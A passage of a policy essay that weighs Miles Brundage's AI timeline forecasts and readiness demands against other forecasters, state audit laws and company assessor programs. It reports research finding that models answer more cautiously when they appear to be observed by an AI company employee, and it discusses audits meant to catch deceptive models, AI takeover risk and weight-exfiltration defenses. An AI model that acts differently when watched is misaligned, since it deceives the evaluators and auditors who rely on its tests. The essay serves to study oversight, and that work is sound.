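Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a different argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each stage takes time. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to be slow too, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted by Taylor).

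Adoption could be slow even if Brundage is right about capability. An AI might surpass every lawyer in 2028 while courts and law firms take until 2045 to reorganize around it. That would give governments much more time to prepare for job losses, which is part of what he means by readiness. It would help less with misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers doesn't have to wait for the bank to adopt AI. AI companies also don't have to wait for others to adopt their models before using them for research.

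Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the lag. An output that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it may save little labor. Once AI meets every requirement, people can hand the task over. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, so Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test and now partly automates that step. If this is the main reason AI's economic impact has been modest, slow adoption so far is a poor guide to the pace of later adoption.

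Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects transformative AI but gives it a later and much wider range of dates. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* in 2025, he guessed that it would first appear between 2029 and 2035. He wouldn't be very surprised if it came much sooner, or surprised at all if it came much later. He joked that such systems would "turn us all into Gary Marcuses", because everyone would look back at the models of 2025 and conclude that those models had barely been thinking.

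Ball thought that current models lacked the ability to act sensibly over long periods and to learn lasting lessons from experience. The longer time horizons METR has measured suggest that the first gap is closing. Whether the second is closing is less clear. Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently, but learning a game while playing it isn't the same as getting better at a job over a year.

Brundage and Ball disagree less about dates than it sounds. Taylor quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", which he gave "very roughly" and which is only about a year before Ball's range begins. They differ more in how much uncertainty they allow, and the record supports Ball's caution. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated AI, though she warned that people who make bold short-term predictions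 tend to be optimists. One of the overestimates was Brundage's forecast that AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive in 2025, which she graded as likely false.

Brundage may have been early rather than wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite reports from April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think releasing a similar model without warning might have caused significant harm.

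### Does the case for acting now need short timelines?

Ball's uncertainty about dates affects which laws he supports. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. He suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he wasn't sure enough of their timing or nature to support a law with real drawbacks. He promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. He concluded from OpenAI's o1 that they had, and backed a later bill, SB 53.

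He worries that legislators who hurry will write today's guesses into law, where they are hard to remove. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that, a few months later, DeepSeek released R1, having apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Brundage wants politicians to feel urgency, which could easily lead them to write more thresholds like this one.

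Delay can also be hard to undo. A reader of Ball's essay replied that inaction during a critical period also commits a country to a path. Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so a legislature that waits for better evidence may have more trouble passing a sensible law.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, share Ball's dislike of premature rules but want governments to start preparing immediately. They assume only "a real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. They also say that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. Their argument depends most on the premise that the institutions for this oversight take years to build, because governments must recruit scarce experts, arrange secure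 testing and draft flexible legal powers.

Suppose an agency needs five years to become competent. It had to begin in 2024 to be ready by 2029, the start of Ball's range, but could wait until 2030 if it only had to be ready by 2035. Nobody knows which date to plan for. Starting early wastes some money if AI progress is slow, but the government will have to improvise if it starts too late.

Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. But the same reasoning would support nearly any program, and governments are short of experts as well as money. The modest version of their argument still shows that the case for building capacity doesn't depend on short timelines.

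Very short timelines make slow preparation less useful. If AI surpasses people by the end of 2027, a five-year program that starts in 2026 will finish too late. Brundage then needs measures that work sooner, such as binding rules for companies, and these impose costs from the day they take effect. For such rules, the timeline matters more than he suggests when he calls good policies "fairly independent of the exact timeline".

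Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators could reduce the problem by passing a rule now that applies only once a specified condition occurs, such as a model showing a certain dangerous ability. Legislators wouldn't have to predict the date, but somebody would have to notice that the condition had been met, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

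## Which policies does he say are missing, and how many now exist?

In "Time's Up for AI Policy", Brundage gave governments and companies about a year to get ready. He wrote that by the end of 2025 the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more expertise in government, including AI engineers and scientists with security clearances. Companies needed a dramatically better safety culture and better processes, and countries needed to make significant progress in talks on rules for military AI. His top priority was for companies to secure the weights of powerful models against theft and leaks.

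In December 2026, nearly a year after his deadline, two of the five demands are partly met and none is clearly met in full.

| Demand | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive US regulation | Partly met | Three states have laws, but Congress has passed none |
| Government expertise | Unclear | Government testers have found real flaws, but this doesn't show a large increase in staff |
| Safety culture and processes | Partly met | Some companies are letting outside assessors in, with limits |
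| Rules for military AI | Unclear | The new state laws and company programs don't deal with it |
| Security of model weights | Unmet | Companies' defenses still looked weak in January 2026 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits American and British government testers with finding safety problems that companies then fixed before release. So some officials clearly have the expertise for this work, but Brundage had asked for many more of them. His early-2026 review of missed opportunities doesn't mention military AI.

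### Why security came first

Most AI regulation works through the company that runs the model. A government can order the company to block requests for help with biological weapons or to cut off an abusive customer. But a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company or its filters. Brundage concluded that if you can't control where the weights go, "you can't govern the technology". He wanted government and industry to build secure chips and datacenters together.

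This makes security necessary for governing a model but not sufficient for governing AI. Brundage thinks rivals usually match a new level of performance within months. Protecting a model's weights therefore delays the spread of its capabilities only until rivals build something similar, though defenders could use those months to fix vulnerable software.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), Brundage answered people who think that AI companies can't keep out a determined foreign government, or that trying would slow research too much. He conceded that attackers need to succeed only once and have enormous resources. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also conceded that a company that let security slow its research by half would fall behind its competitors, and that it couldn't require security clearances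 for everyone, because many of its best researchers aren't citizens. He gave up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

Weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle the file directly, even inside the company. A datacenter could let questions and answers through while limiting how much data leaves. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte can leave each day. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But a popular chatbot that sends out 100 million answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, needs a limit of at least 200 gigabytes. The same theft would then take ten days, unless the datacenter also checked what kind of data was leaving. (Brundage says that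 writing out a trillion parameters at one per second would take hundreds of thousands of years. It would take about 32,000.)

He would reserve the strictest protection for the few most sensitive models. Several people would have to approve any transfer of their weights, guards would protect the chips, and well-funded teams of friendly hackers would continually test the defenses. He wanted governments and philanthropists to share the cost by funding research and publishing secure designs that any company could use.

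Progress has been hard to see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that thieves had stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies and that many more thefts had probably gone unreported. The known thefts don't show that anyone had stolen a leading model's weights, so the "unmet" score is based on experts' judgment that defenses are weak.

### From models to companies

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* (May 2025), Brundage argued that outsiders should spend less time asking whether a particular model is safe and more time asking whether the company behind it will cause a catastrophe. Security depends on the whole company, including whether employees can open work accounts on their own phones. A company may also use its most capable model only internally, where a test triggered by a product launch would miss it.

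Companies also change more slowly than their products. By Brundage's count, Anthropic had publicly updated its safety policy at most four times, while it had released more systems than that and changed many of them repeatedly. Since there are few outside experts, he preferred that they study companies rather than individual systems. He still wanted them to test some systems, because they can't tell whether a company follows its policy without looking at the details.

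His best argument is that AI companies could cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, and an AI company could likewise give testers a safer version of a model than the one its customers use. Testing that version more carefully wouldn't show whether customers use the same one, so testers would need to see internal records, talk to employees and check how the company uses its computing power.

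With AI, though, the model might be cheating rather than the company. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the user. Interviews and records are less useful here because even an honest company may not know that its model is doing this.

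In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), Brundage named three things that frontier AI governance needs: standards that define "safe and secure enough", incentives for companies to meet them, and evidence that lets others check. He wants Congress to fine companies that violate specific standards, while encouraging them to report mistakes honestly. He prefers this to a patchwork of state laws or leaving the job to Europe. He also wants insurers, investors and government buyers to apply pressure, partly so that a company can't escape it by capturing a single regulator.

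Evidence alone does little if companies can ignore it. Miranda Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testing won't make frontier models safe without audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Triage

By early 2026, Brundage had lowered his aim and hoped to "80/20" AI policy, which means removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress and an earlier start would have allowed. He wasn't sure even this was possible. The numbers are best read as a slogan, because nobody has measured the total risk.

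Brundage listed four opportunities that governments and companies missed in 2025. The first was strong regulation, and the second was defense against misuse. Governments cut public health programs when they could have ordered vaccines in advance or made germ-killing ultraviolet lamps cheaper, and nobody properly started fixing open source software before AI-equipped hackers attacked it. The third was safety research, which remained small, "mom and pop" work that lacked money and access to companies' private information. The fourth was AI auditing, which had too few auditors because no law had created enough demand for them.

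Brundage therefore focuses on the worst outcomes, such as a biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover, or a stable global dictatorship. He expects society to fail to prevent some lesser disasters, including a cruel economic transition, widespread AI addiction, and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. This is a much lower bar than his original idea of readiness, which included sharing AI's wealth fairly. He thinks the bare minimum might be enough to avoid the worst because most people don't want to kill everyone, companies have selfish reasons to be somewhat cautious, and AI can help with defense.

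Triage makes sense only in an emergency. If AI progress is slower than Brundage expects, policymakers who follow this advice will neglect problems they had time to solve.

He applies the same reasoning to audits. He would start with the top few dozen AI companies, or fewer, and a narrow set of risks. If there were 200 qualified auditors in the world, ten could go to each of 20 companies, or one to each of 200. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which one person can't provide.

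The drawback is that nobody checks the 70th most capable company. Brundage agrees that such a company may pose significant risks within about a year, which is more likely if, as he argues, others can build powerful AI cheaply. But he says it isn't even clear that anyone will get the *seventh* company's biggest risks under control.

### What an audit could find

Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It is a think tank that develops standards and tools for audits and plans some pilots, but it doesn't want to become a large audit firm. Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier companies, and an insurance company that works on AI risks and has an interest in more auditing.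 Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the money.

Brundage thinks people can support audits without agreeing about AGI. Industries developed to test electrical products and protect online payments, so outside checks would make sense even if AI were an ordinary technology. Dean Ball, who is much more cautious than Brundage about legislating early, advises AVERI and coauthored *Frontier AI Auditing*.

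In that paper, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a rigorous outside check that uses private information to test a company's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with relevant standards. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
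| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information about it | Yes |
| 2 | At least months | Extensive internal documents, staff in several departments, and the system with its safeguards removed | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years | The inner workings of every model, and anything else that concerns them | No |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough about models, hardware and management to detect active deception | No |

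They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 soon for the leading companies. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate cheating like Volkswagen's, which calls for Level 3 or 4. The audits that were feasible in 2026 are therefore weakest against the kind of failure that most worries Brundage.

Companies have begun to offer outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host evaluators who can see roughly what the companies' own risk teams see. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which named four organizations as its first "embedded assessors" in November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very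 narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That's reasonable for a pilot, but Level 2 requires interviews across several departments, so a group that can't interview employees can't reach that level, however good its tests are.

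More access could make auditors less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Amodei says the company may redact sensitive information but not merely unfavorable findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still depend on politics and commerce.

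These programs improve process, so the demand about companies counts as partly met. They show much less about safety culture, because outsiders can't observe it without talking freely to employees.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brundage thinks industry lobbying badly weakened both laws. A company in California must publish a safety policy "even if it's garbage", he writes, and New York will merely require "detailed garbage". Neither law requires anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its policy. California is still deciding how to carry out SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices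 to influence AI governance around the world.

Illinois has addressed the complaint about checking. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check each company against its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. In Brundage's terms, the law adds evidence and incentives but lets companies write much of the standard.

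The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, two years after Brundage's deadline and just after the date by which he expected clearly superhuman AI. The revenue threshold may also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which is a serious gap if he is right that such models will become cheap to build.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, argued that companies could not comply with the audit requirement because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet they would face penalties of up to $3 million. Brundage agrees that auditors are scarce and that the standards need work, but he thinks this is a reason to require audits, since few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire them. The delay until 2028 partly satisfies both sides, provided that someone uses the time to write the standards.

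The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. That justifies rating Brundage's request "partly met", though he asked for comprehensive regulation and these laws focus on severe risks.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Kahn notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers of models with "systemic risk" are also supposed to give outside evaluators free access. Brundage feared that American pressure would weaken enforcement.

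### Waiting for Congress

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 1, 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), but testing under the order is voluntary. The advocacy group ARI claims that the administration nevertheless regularly blocks frontier model releases, using criteria it hasn't specified. If so, companies have a strong incentive to satisfy the administration but lack the published standards that Brundage wants to accompany such an incentive.

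Legislators have at least produced drafts. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September went further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law before overriding them.

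Brundage prefers one federal law, so he doesn't have to oppose the override itself. The danger is that Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker. If a three-year override began in early 2027 and covered the Illinois audits, it would cancel them for 2028 and 2029.

Some opponents distrust the companies' support for regulation. In November, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He is right that leading companies can use rules to burden smaller rivals. But the Illinois audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Brundage complains that industry lobbied to weaken SB 53 and RAISE. Companies can support regulation in public and still fight over the details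 that would constrain them.

Brundage was more frustrated with people who shared his concerns but had decided to wait. He said dozens of influential people in AI companies and government were telling themselves that Congress is broken and nothing happens in an election year. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because no law will pass if everyone who could push for one waits. He urged them to seek a federal compromise before the November 2026 elections.

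No compromise passed. The pessimists predicted this correctly, but that doesn't show that a greater effort would have failed too. Illinois is better evidence for Brundage, since its legislators passed the country's first audit requirement in the same election year, over industry objections. But they had an easier job than Congress, because one party controls the state's government.
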